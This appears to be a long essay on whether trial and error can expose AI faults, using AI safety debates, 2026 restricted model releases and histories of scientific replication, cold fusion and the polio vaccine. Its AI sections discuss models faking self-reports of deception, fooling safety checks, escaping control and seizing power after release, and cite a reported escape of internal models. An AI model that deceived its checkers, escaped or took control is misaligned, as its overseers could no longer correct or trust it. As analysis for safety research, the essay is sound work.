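Max Harms has proposed building AI whose only aim is to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown and helps people find its mistakes. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, his 2025 reply to Wentworth, he imagines such a system, called Yunna, that is roughly as capable as a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150. It thinks in readable language. Specialists examine its internal workings, security staff set traps for it, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. Its training examples reward it for shutting down when told to and for reporting any copy of itself that suggests a plot. But the examples contain mistakes, so its idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong. Harms asks whether the team could correct it step by step.

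Harms thinks this would probably fail and that trying it would be reckless, but he doesn't think anyone can know it would fail. People monitoring the system might notice a jump in ability and switch it off. A system trained to report its own bad behaviour might help them look for more. If it offered an argument about what corrigibility really means, the team could have other software reword the argument to remove anything designed to persuade, then give it to sceptical philosophers.

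Harms then puts the chance of a sudden jump ruining the project at 25%, of deception (including hidden problems) at 50%, and of confusion about the goal at 70%. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms calls this thinking out loud, and it deserves no more weight than that. The three are unlikely to be independent, since a team that is good at catching deception is probably good at noticing jumps too, which would raise the figure. Any danger missing from the list would lower it.

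In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected to an earlier step. Training can directly reward Yunna only for writing as though it had searched its own mind for plots, and faking that writing may be easier than doing the search. He pointed out that current models, like people, settle on an answer and then invent an account of how they reached it.

Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student who gets one equation right may be cheating or guessing. If the student also solves harder equations, works with the teacher out of the room and explains the principles in an essay, it eventually becomes reasonable to say the student knows algebra. Wentworth replied that when people measure something convenient instead of what they care about, they have usually misunderstood how the two are related. He thinks most fields that avoid this mistake do so because enough of their customers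 can recognise a bad product.

Customers can recognise when a chatbot insults them. They are much worse at recognising confident medical advice that is wrong, and worse still at telling whether a polite model would behave the same way if nothing indicated that it was being watched. Each side's argument therefore depends on different assumptions for different faults.

| Possible failure | What has to be true for the loop to break | What has to be true for it to survive |
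|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | The new system does serious harm before anyone can react | People notice the jump while they can still stop the system |
| Deception | A deceptive system passes almost every test that an honest one passes | Varied tests and inspection of its internals can tell them apart |
| Problems hidden by training for approval | Judges overlook faults in consistent ways, and training favours those faults | Independent checks find what the judges missed |
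| Not knowing what to look for | Harm appears late, or in a place nobody thought to check | Early signs appear, and people can still change course |

People can learn from a failure only after someone notices it, so failed releases provide evidence mainly about faults that get noticed. A long run of noticed and repaired failures shows that trial and error works for faults of that kind, but provides very little evidence of how many faults went unnoticed.

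### The restricted releases of 2026

If public use can reveal some faults but not others, a company has to decide how long to look for the others before releasing a new model. In 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company affected. According to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February. In April the company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their own software. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

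On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, X-Risk Daily (2026) reported. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", again at the government's request, while assessors examined its capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

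Anthropic and the government restricted these models because of what they could do, before there was much public use to learn from, so none of these was a failed release in the sense used here. The restrictions may have prevented serious harm, but they also delayed whatever ordinary users would have discovered. Anthropic's own staff had already been working with Mythos for months.

### The case against delay

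The AI Futures post, from about late June 2026, objects to this combination. Either Eli Lifland or Daniel Kokotajlo probably wrote it. Reletter's *AI Futures Research Notes*, a page in a newsletter directory, lists them as the two writers for the project's secondary blog, where the post appeared. The post mostly uses "I", and its acknowledgements describe the views as the author's own.

The post describes a two-step cycle in which a company first uses a model internally, where it helps with the AI research that produces a more capable successor, and then releases the successor to the public. If the successor has the goal of seizing control and is able to, it does so after release. Otherwise, the company uses it internally and the cycle repeats. The post argues that safety checks just before a public release come too late, even though the catastrophe would happen after one, because the earlier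 model has already shaped the successor's goals inside the company. By the time a successor could take over the world, it might also be able to deceive the people running the checks, defeat efforts to stop its release, or escape.

Holding back public release therefore does not address the most dangerous step and, according to the post, makes it worse by widening the gap between what the company's models can do and what everyone else has seen. Legislators and journalists form their views from weaker models, outside researchers cannot study the strongest ones, and a few people have the most powerful technology to themselves. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

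Some of these benefits do not depend on trial and error. Public release can spread power and alert governments even if it reveals no new fault. Wentworth's objections apply more strongly to the hope that release will help people understand a model's risks, because users are unlikely to find a deception that the company's own specialists have missed. Users might still find it by accident, because there are many of them and some make odd requests, but the post gives no reason to rely on this.

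In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* tried to measure the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Brinton used a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to compare the best Claude model that most Anthropic employees could use with the best one available to the public, day by day from late February to late September. The internal model led by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 if the weeks without Fable 5 are included. The government's order therefore added little to the average. Most of the gap came from the ordinary interval between internal use and release, which the company controls.

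### Misuse and faster rivals

One objection the post considers to its own argument is that delaying release helps most against misuse, because criminals and terrorists cannot use a model they cannot access. The post accepts that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because public release also gives more defenders access and reveals the risks. In the long term, it expects delay to do harm, mostly by leaving society less prepared. It adds that biological weapons may call for more caution than hacking because they are harder to defend against, although a model can refuse such requests without hampering defenders much.

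The post goes further on Mythos, saying Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That sets a high bar for delaying a release. Preventing a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would be worth a few months' delay, even though such attacks would fall well short of global catastrophe. The post grants that the delay had some advantages. One was that the selected organisations could start securing their software before Anthropic offered a model of that class to everyone. The post's general warning about the gap is more persuasive than its verdict on Mythos.

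According to the post, the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it helps rivals. A competitor can use a public model for its own AI research, or train a cheaper model on its answers (distillation). Either would speed up AI development generally and shrink the leader's advantage, leaving less time for safety work. The post tentatively concludes that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, but it does not estimate either. It suggests blocking public users from doing advanced AI research with the model, which it says Anthropic has begun trying to do.

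The post also takes seriously an indirect argument for delay, which is that rules on public release might be a first step towards rules on internal use, even if they do some harm by themselves. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards that cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. A model kept inside a company can still affect people outside it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped internal testing and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

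### Delaying internal use instead

By November, people were arguing about which use to delay rather than whether to delay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too dangerous for the public. More than two dozen sources told her that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast.

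The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a different conclusion from the same fear. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that a company that cannot trust a model with the public certainly should not trust it to build the next one. He compares this to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the argument as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

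Patel says the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve before letting a model build its successor. His argument works well for faults in the model itself, because a model that sabotages its users' work may also sabotage its successor, and monitors that miss the first will probably miss the second. It works less well for misuse. A company does not have to worry much about its own engineers asking for a bioweapon, so a perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few hundred vetted engineers but very dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to attack a power grid. The 2026 restrictions were mainly about hacking, so they are poor examples for his argument.

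Patel also expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes. As research speeds up, a two-month delay covers more progress. Preparing a public version takes work on safeguards, legal questions and cloud services that doesn't help internal research, and each release may anger people whose jobs it threatens. For now, companies still have a strong reason to release models, because they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Patel thinks this reason will weaken once the leading company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

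In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They also don't address what anyone would learn while waiting.

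*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. Patel would instead require at least 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor, so that outsiders could look for faults too.

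To address the problem of rivals, Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research. This weakens his plan, because ninety days of public use would then reveal nothing directly about how the model behaves when it does that research, the use he fears most. The testing period that annawang proposes could fill this gap, but only if the testers give the model the same kind of work it will later do for the company.

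## How science finds and corrects its errors

Christiano's worry that a bad test result doesn't force anyone to act applies to science in general. Scientists often say that science corrects itself because somebody will eventually repeat the work behind a wrong published result, get a different answer and correct the record. This has happened many times, but researchers have only fairly recently tried to measure how reliably it happens and what it depends on.

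### The classic view

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that inquiry corrects itself if people carry it far enough. He modeled this on sampling. A merchant can estimate what share of a shipload of wheat is good by counting the good grains in a sample. A sample of 100 grains will usually come within about ten percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 10,000 within about one. If the merchant samples fairly and keeps going, the same method that produced the early error also reduces it.

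Karl Popper argued that scientists should look for results that would refute their theories, since a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He did not expect individual scientists to be impartial about this. He imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that happened to agree with the best science elsewhere. Popper denied that this would fully count as science, because Crusoe had nobody else to check his results.

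Even in the classic view, correction needs other people. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, and by the early 1980s many scientists treated it as a reason not to worry. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity* quotes a 1981 statement in the journal Science that any experiment that seems significant "will be repeated and retested in numerous ways". In the same period, officials at the US National Institutes of Health denied that fraud was a significant problem.

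### When nobody checks

*Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) cites a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals, going back to 1900, which found that about 1% of papers were replications (repeats of earlier studies). Only 18% of those replications repeated the original method directly, and fewer than half were by people who had no part in the original work.

Ioannidis also used an estimate of how many errors there are to find. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If a typical study has a 35% chance of detecting a true effect, 35 of the true ideas will produce positive results. So will about 5% of the false ideas, or 45 of 900, under the usual test of statistical significance. That makes 45 of the 80 positive results, or 56%, wrong. Because researchers rarely replicate studies, Ioannidis estimated that about 53% of positive findings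 are unchallenged errors and another 43% are true but unconfirmed.

These figures depend heavily on the guess that one idea in ten is true. If half are true, only one positive result in eight is wrong by the same arithmetic. Ioannidis allows a range from 30% to 95% for unchallenged errors, depending on the field and the amount of bias. His argument about institutions is firmer than his numbers, because it depends only on the observation that few people check results.

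Ioannidis argues that the number of correct results can grow while the number of wrong ones grows faster. This is his answer to the objection that science obviously works, since aeroplanes fly and computers get faster. He also gives examples of whole fields going astray, such as phrenology, whose practitioners spent much of the nineteenth century reading character from bumps on the skull.

Scientists have had good career reasons not to check each other's work. Journals prefer new findings, and Gelman (2014) quotes the psychologist Alex Holcombe's complaint that publishing confirmations or corrections "became a losing proposition". Scientists are also slow to correct themselves. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects statements from 13 researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, and its survey suggests that such doubts are common but rarely made public.

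Vazire and Holcombe (2021) want each field to show that it corrects itself instead of assuming it. They consider the usual safeguards, peer review and institutional committees, inadequate, and would look for transparency and for signs that people actually criticise published work. In an earlier talk, Vazire (2020) said scientists should give their critics "all the ammunition they need to find our errors". A field could be transparent without being criticised, for example if it posted all its data online and nobody examined it.

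Most of these critics still think science corrects itself in the end. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, which reports an attempt to repeat laboratory studies of cancer, begins with a conventional paragraph on how science efficiently identifies its false starts. The paper then accepts everything in that paragraph except the word "efficiently".

### Repeating a hundred psychology studies

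The best-known attempt to measure the problem directly began in November 2011. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported on 100 replications, with 270 contributing authors. The original studies came from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Teams chose from a limited pool of articles, to make it harder to pick easy targets. By default, they repeated the last experiment in each article. They asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on the plan, then registered the plan publicly before running the study. Another analyst repeated each team's calculations.

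Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all of those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have found them too, but only 35 did. The average effect was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The collaboration used several measures because it knew of no single right way to decide whether a study had replicated.

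| Measure of success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant result in the same direction | 36% |
| The replication team's own judgement | 39% |
| Original effect inside the replication's margin of error | 47% |
| Significant effect after pooling old and new data | 68% |

The last figure is inflated because it reuses the original data, from studies that journals had mostly accepted for their positive results. By the test of statistical significance, about half of the cognitive psychology results replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. The sample was also not random. Teams tended to pass over studies that needed monkeys, brain scanners or other special resources, so the project may not represent that kind of work.

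Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the data from that paper's 100 replications were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. Their main complaint was that many replications had not really repeated the original studies. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Gilbert and colleagues estimated how much such differences matter using another project, in which 36 laboratories repeated the same set of studies. Any one laboratory's result fell inside another's margin of error only 65.5% of the time. At that rate, about 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original finding was true.

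They also found that 59.7% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan beforehand, compared with 15.4% when they had not. This suggested to them that some replications had copied the original studies poorly, which biased the project towards failure.

In the project's reply, *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six departures that Gilbert and colleagues gave as examples. A fourth study had replicated successfully despite the change. The link between endorsement and successful replication may also exist because authors who doubted their own finding were less willing to endorse a test of it. And 18 of the authors counted as not endorsing had never answered.

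The effect sizes seem to favour the project. If the replications had differed from the originals only at random, about half of their effects would have been larger, but 83% were smaller. Gilbert and colleagues also relied on the margin-of-error measure, which the psychologist Lakens (2016) called basically impossible to interpret, and he blamed the project for using it first. Still, the project's members claimed less than many newspaper readers probably inferred. They wrote that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and that neither was yet warranted.

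*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski, 2020) later tested the complaint about poor copies, using ten of the replications whose original authors had raised concerns beforehand. Experts reviewed and revised the plans before anyone collected new data, and laboratories then ran both the old and revised plans. The median effect was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor copying therefore did not explain the small effects in these ten replications, though ten disputed cases cannot give a success rate for psychology as a whole.

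Newer evidence covers more fields. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 49% succeeded by the usual test of significance. Across 13 measures of success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Outsiders often cannot check a result even without running a new study, because they lack the data. A related part of the same programme found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Researchers could at least roughly reproduce the published result 91% of the time when they had both data and computer code, but only 38% of the time when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

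The same programme asked people to predict which findings would replicate, and they were right about three-quarters of the time. So expert readers can often tell which results are unreliable, but this does little good if they only say so in private.

According to The Psychologist, Brian Nosek, who led the 2015 project, told reporters that it showed science correcting itself and that the volunteers would get little individual credit. Both remarks seem right, and they support Ioannidis's point, since the check on papers from 2008 came seven years later and only because hundreds of people did work that their profession hardly rewarded.

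### The experimenter's regress

The argument between Gilbert and the project's members is an example of what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that a failed replication counts against a finding only if the replicators did the work properly. But much experimental skill is hard to put into words, so others cannot tell from the report alone whether the work was good. Collins says "the argument can go on forever" if the best sign of a good experiment is that it gives the right answer and people disagree about what that answer is.

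Collins developed the idea while studying gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. Physicists could tell which detectors were good only if they knew whether waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

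Critics tried to settle the dispute by feeding pulses of known energy into the cylinders to see which detectors picked them up best. Weber's method did worse, but he could object that real waves might not resemble the pulses. By the mid-1970s most physicists had still rejected his claim to have detected gravitational waves.

The sociologist Harry Collins concluded that the evidence alone had not forced physicists to reject Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagreed and argued that they had ordinary good reasons. Weber's computer program contained an error. He had also reported that his detector and another group's had registered signals at the same moments, but he had confused the time zones and was comparing readings taken about four hours apart. Franklin seems right that Weber's critics did not prevail by social means alone.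 The experimenter's regress, in which researchers can't tell whether a detector works without already knowing what it should detect, is still a problem where nobody can find such a plain mistake, or where the people who could find it have no access to the data.

Physicists later found a practical way to limit the regress. At LIGO, which detected gravitational waves in 2015, a few people secretly added false signals to the data. If the analysts found them, that was some evidence that they would also find a real one. The regress is less of a problem when people can agree on a test before they know its result.

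### Cold fusion and the neutrinos that seemed too fast

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion, which powers the sun, normally needs enormous heat or pressure. They had run an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, with a rod of palladium as one electrode. They said the jar gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They had a rival at a nearby university, and the University of Utah wanted patents.

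Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann disclosed very little about their 1989 cold fusion experiment. Reporters heard the claim before other scientists could read a paper, and the short paper that appeared in April left out details that others needed, including the obvious comparison, what happened when the same apparatus ran on ordinary water. Laboratories worked from faxed copies, newspaper photographs and television footage. But the equipment was cheap and thousands of chemists knew how to use it, so many could try the experiment. Some early confirmations soon proved wrong. The Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons, which fusion should release, but withdrew the claim within days because its detector had been responding to heat.

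Physicists attacked the radiation claims first. Ordinary fusion of this kind should release nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the jar for long. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands a second. A group at MIT examined their evidence for gamma rays, partly by using footage from a television broadcast, and showed that the signal had the wrong shape. On 1 May a Caltech team told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore that it had found no fusion and suggested how the heat measurements might have gone wrong.

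Most physicists had stopped believing the claim by then, less than six weeks after the press conference. A US government panel reached much the same conclusion in November. But nobody could establish exactly what had happened in the original jars, and supporters replied, as the regress predicts, that laboratories that found nothing had not packed enough hydrogen into the palladium or had not waited long enough. A small group of researchers kept working on cold fusion for decades.

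In September 2011 OPERA, a large group of physicists with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported an equally surprising result. The group had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The neutrinos arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have, which should be impossible according to Einstein's theory of relativity.

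OPERA's members had spent months looking for a mistake. They published a long paper on how they had measured the distance, synchronised the clocks and allowed for delays in the electronics, and asked other physicists to examine it. They offered no theory to explain the result.

Anyone could read the paper, but few could repeat the measurement, because it required a neutrino beam and a huge detector. Physicists could still compare the claim with other evidence. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The comparison was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, but it gave readers a good reason to doubt the claim.

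In the autumn CERN sent shorter pulses, which made the timing of each neutrino clearer, and OPERA got nearly the same result. The new run removed one possible source of error but used the same clocks and cables, so it repeated the fault. In February 2012 OPERA announced that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal had been loose, which made the neutrinos appear to arrive early. A clock fault had pushed the result slightly the other way. In March ICARUS, another detector in the same mountain, reported neutrinos travelling at about the speed of light. By June, less than nine months after the first announcement, OPERA and three neighbouring experiments all agreed with that result.

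Cold fusion lost most of its scientific support in weeks, while OPERA's loose cable took about five months to come out, even though OPERA was the more open team. Cold fusion was cheap to test, so many people could look for it at once. Outsiders could give reasons why OPERA's result was probably wrong, but only people with access to the equipment could find the cable. Because the team kept looking and openly reported what it found, physicists learned that the result was wrong and why, which left little to argue about.

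Both announcements made headlines around the world, so publicity alone does not explain the difference either. OPERA presented its result as a puzzle that others should try to refute, while the University of Utah presented cold fusion as a future source of energy. Within weeks the state had voted $5 million for cold fusion, and anyone who questioned the measurement was then also threatening a public investment. OPERA's openness also had consequences for its leaders, two of whom resigned in March 2012 after a vote of no confidence divided the team.

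### Experiments and demonstrations

Most people heard about cold fusion and faster-than-light neutrinos from journalists, who passed on claims that few viewers could check. Sometimes organisers let the public watch the test itself. What the public sees may not be an experiment, even though showing it seems more open.

Collins distinguishes experiments from demonstrations. People run an experiment when they don't know the answer, and it often goes wrong or gives an unclear result. They run a demonstration when they already expect a particular result and want to convince or teach an audience. Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist, worked out his effects in a basement laboratory at the Royal Institution in London and practised them until they succeeded every time, before performing them in the lecture theatre upstairs. His audience saw clear, reliable effects because the failures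 had happened in the basement.

Demonstrations are useful and need not be dishonest, but an audience can mistake one for an experiment and think it has watched a fair test of an open question. This happens partly because of what Collins calls "distance lends enchantment". The further people are from scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them, because they don't see the choices that went into it.

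### A train and an airliner

*Crash!*, a chapter by Collins and Trevor Pinch of Cornell University (2002), uses two crashes from 1984 to show how this can happen. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks. It had already dropped and burned flasks in front of the public, but according to *Discover*, people still did not believe the flasks were safe. So on 17 July 1984 the board drove an unmanned train into one at 100 miles an hour.

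Amusing Planet's *The Nuclear Flask Train Crash Test* (2024) describes a public event with viewing stands, live commentary, music and refreshments. More than 300 reporters and photographers came, and hundreds of millions of people saw the film within a day. The flask flew about 55 metres and hardly leaked. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

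An engineer would have been less impressed by the train crash. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) compares it with a less frightening official safety test, which a full-size flask had passed four months earlier. That flask was dropped nine metres onto a hard target and hit it at only about 30 miles an hour, but the greatest force on it was 75 million newtons, more than twice the 29 million in the crash. The locomotive crumpled and absorbed much of the blow, whereas the target under the dropped flask barely gave way.

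The board's engineers therefore had strong grounds to expect the flask to survive. They had also tested models at half, quarter and eighth scale and calculated the likely forces in advance. The crash was partly a show, but it did give them some new measurements. Tso's admiration for the original programme is no surprise, since Tso works for Arup, an engineering firm that took part in it. The board could use the paper's comparison of forces to argue that its routine test was harsher than a terrible accident, but critics could also use it to argue that the famous crash was milder than it looked.

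Viewers also could not judge what the organisers had left out. The wagon lay on its side across the track with its wheel units already detached. Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen a crash the flask was sure to survive, and that wheels might have dug into the ground and held the flask in the train's path. The crash did not test a long fire afterwards, a collision with rock or a badly closed lid. Engineers had studied some of these dangers separately, but the film did not include that work. Marshall invited people to conclude that the flasks were safe from a film that showed one flask surviving one kind of crash.

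The American crash misled viewers in the opposite direction. Many people who survive the impact of an air crash die in the fire that follows, because fuel from torn tanks turns into a fine mist that ignites easily. Anti-misting kerosene, which had done well in smaller tests, contains an additive that makes the fuel form larger drops instead. On 1 December 1984, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed a Boeing 720 fueled with it by remote control in the California desert.

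They had carefully planned for the aircraft to land on its belly with its wings level and slide between steel blades that would rip open the fuel tanks. Instead, the left wing hit the ground first and the aircraft swung round. One of the blades cut into an engine that was still running, and a fireball engulfed the aircraft. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put out the fire. On television, the additive looked like a clear failure.

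Engineers who studied the crash could interpret it differently. The blade had opened up a hot engine, releasing burning oil and fuel together, a much stronger source of ignition than the test had planned for. Supporters of the additive argued that ordinary kerosene would have burned worse. Investigators later estimated that about a quarter of a full load of passengers might have escaped, which is a poor result for a safety measure but better than most people would guess from the film.

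Supporters had an obvious interest in this reading, and an additive that works only in crashes that go as planned may not be worth having. The organisers had publicly called the event a demonstration and promised a visible success, which made these points harder to weigh. If they had repeated the crash several times in private, the bad landing would have been one result among several. Airlines never adopted the fuel. To find out how much it had helped that day, the engineers would have needed to crash another Boeing 720 in the same way with ordinary kerosene in its tanks.

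## What failed trials taught medicine and aviation

The train and airliner crashes of 1984 were planned, and nobody was aboard. Most products fail without such planning, while people are using them, and someone has to work out afterwards what went wrong. Investigators did this unusually well twice in the mid-1950s, for a polio vaccine that gave some children the disease and for an airliner that broke up in flight. They had a duty to find the cause and the money to do it, whereas scientific errors often last until somebody chooses to repeat a study.

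### The 1954 polio trial

Polio is a viral infection that mostly harmed children, leaving some paralysed and a few unable to breathe without a machine. In 1952 Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh developed a vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. The treatment had to last long enough to leave no live virus in the vaccine, but not so long that the vaccine became useless. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the March of Dimes appeals, paid for Salk's research and organised a national trial.

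The trial had to be very large because polio was rare. Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that with 40,000 vaccinated children and 40,000 others, a vaccine that prevented half of all cases might lead to 10 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference that could easily happen by chance. The number of polio cases also rose and fell on its own. Reported cases dropped by more than two-thirds from 1931 to 1932, so anyone who had given a worthless vaccine to the whole country in 1931 could have claimed success, much as Connecticut's governor did with his speeding campaign.

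The foundation first planned to vaccinate second-grade pupils and compare them with the grades above and below. Some health departments refused to take part on those terms. Doctors who knew that a child had received the vaccine might hesitate to diagnose polio, and families who volunteered might differ from those who did not. In about half the trial areas, therefore, volunteers were randomly assigned to receive the vaccine or a placebo injection of salt water, and neither the families nor the doctors knew who had received which. The other areas kept the original plan. Salk hated the placebo design. Brandt (1978), in *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity*, quotes him calling it a "fetish of orthodoxy" and saying that he would feel responsible for every child who became paralysed after a placebo.

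The study covered more than 1.8 million children, most of whom had no injection.

| Group | Children | Cases of paralysis | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas: neither (mostly non-volunteers) | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Other areas: vaccinated second grade | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas: first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

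In the placebo areas, vaccinated children had 71% fewer cases of paralysis than those given the placebo. Comparing grades would have given an estimate of about 62%. That estimate was too low because volunteers faced a higher risk to begin with, as shown by the higher rate of paralysis in the placebo group than among non-volunteers. Volunteers tended to come from better-off homes, and children in cleaner surroundings were less likely to have met the virus as babies, when their mothers' antibodies still protected them.

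Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan evaluated the trial. He had demanded complete control, with no deadline or outside pressure, and the foundation agreed. He announced the results on 12 April 1955, and the government licensed six companies to make the vaccine the same day.

### Live virus in some batches

On 25 April the US Public Health Service heard that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. Five more reports came from California the next day. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), some of the places with cases had no other known polio at the time, and the paralysis tended to begin in the limb that had received the injection. Both facts made coincidence less likely, though some of the hundreds of thousands of vaccinated children would have caught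 polio anyway. On 27 April the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine. Within an hour the company had told all its distributors to recover the remaining vaccine.

The next day the service set up a national unit to collect details of every suspected case, including the injection date, the vaccine's maker and where the paralysis began. State health departments and more than 40 laboratories sent in reports. The unit published its findings as it went along, and *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* reports that the New York Times printed them on its front page for a month.

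The maker's name was the most useful detail. By late May the unit had counted 113 polio cases among nearly 5.4 million recently vaccinated people, or about 2 per 100,000. That figure alone would have been hard to interpret, because polio varied so much from year to year. When the unit separated the cases by maker, it found a rate of 17 per 100,000 for Cutter and a combined rate of less than 1 for the other four companies whose vaccine was in use.

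Investigators used batch numbers to narrow the search further. Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis*, linked 98 of 204 cases to a single production batch, which had supplied about 73,000 of Cutter's 405,000 injections. They linked no cases to another batch that had supplied 34,000. The danger therefore varied between batches of Cutter's vaccine, and the investigators could look for something that had gone wrong in particular ones.

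They also compared the children with laboratory monkeys. When a researcher at Johns Hopkins injected live poliovirus into the right leg of 32 monkeys, 23 became paralysed first in that leg. Paralysis had also started in the injected limb in 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, but in only one of ten cases among people who had received vaccine from another company, Eli Lilly. Relatives of the Cutter children tended to fall ill later than the children themselves, as they would if the children had passed the virus on.

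In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall counted 204 cases linked to Cutter vaccine. Of these people, 158 had some paralysis and 11 died. Only 79 had received the vaccine, while 105 were relatives of vaccinated people and 20 were other contacts in their communities. Later counts differ slightly. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

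Investigators took weeks to identify the dangerous batches and much longer to explain how the virus had survived. The government's final report on Cutter, which TIME summarised in 1955, concluded that six of 17 lots had contained infectious amounts of live virus. It attributed this to inadequate treatment with formaldehyde but did not establish exactly why the treatment had failed. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Pandemic Flu, the Cutter Incident and Vaccine Liability* attributes the failure to a virus-filtering problem shared by all five makers. Poor filtering can leave clumps of material that shield the virus inside them from formaldehyde.

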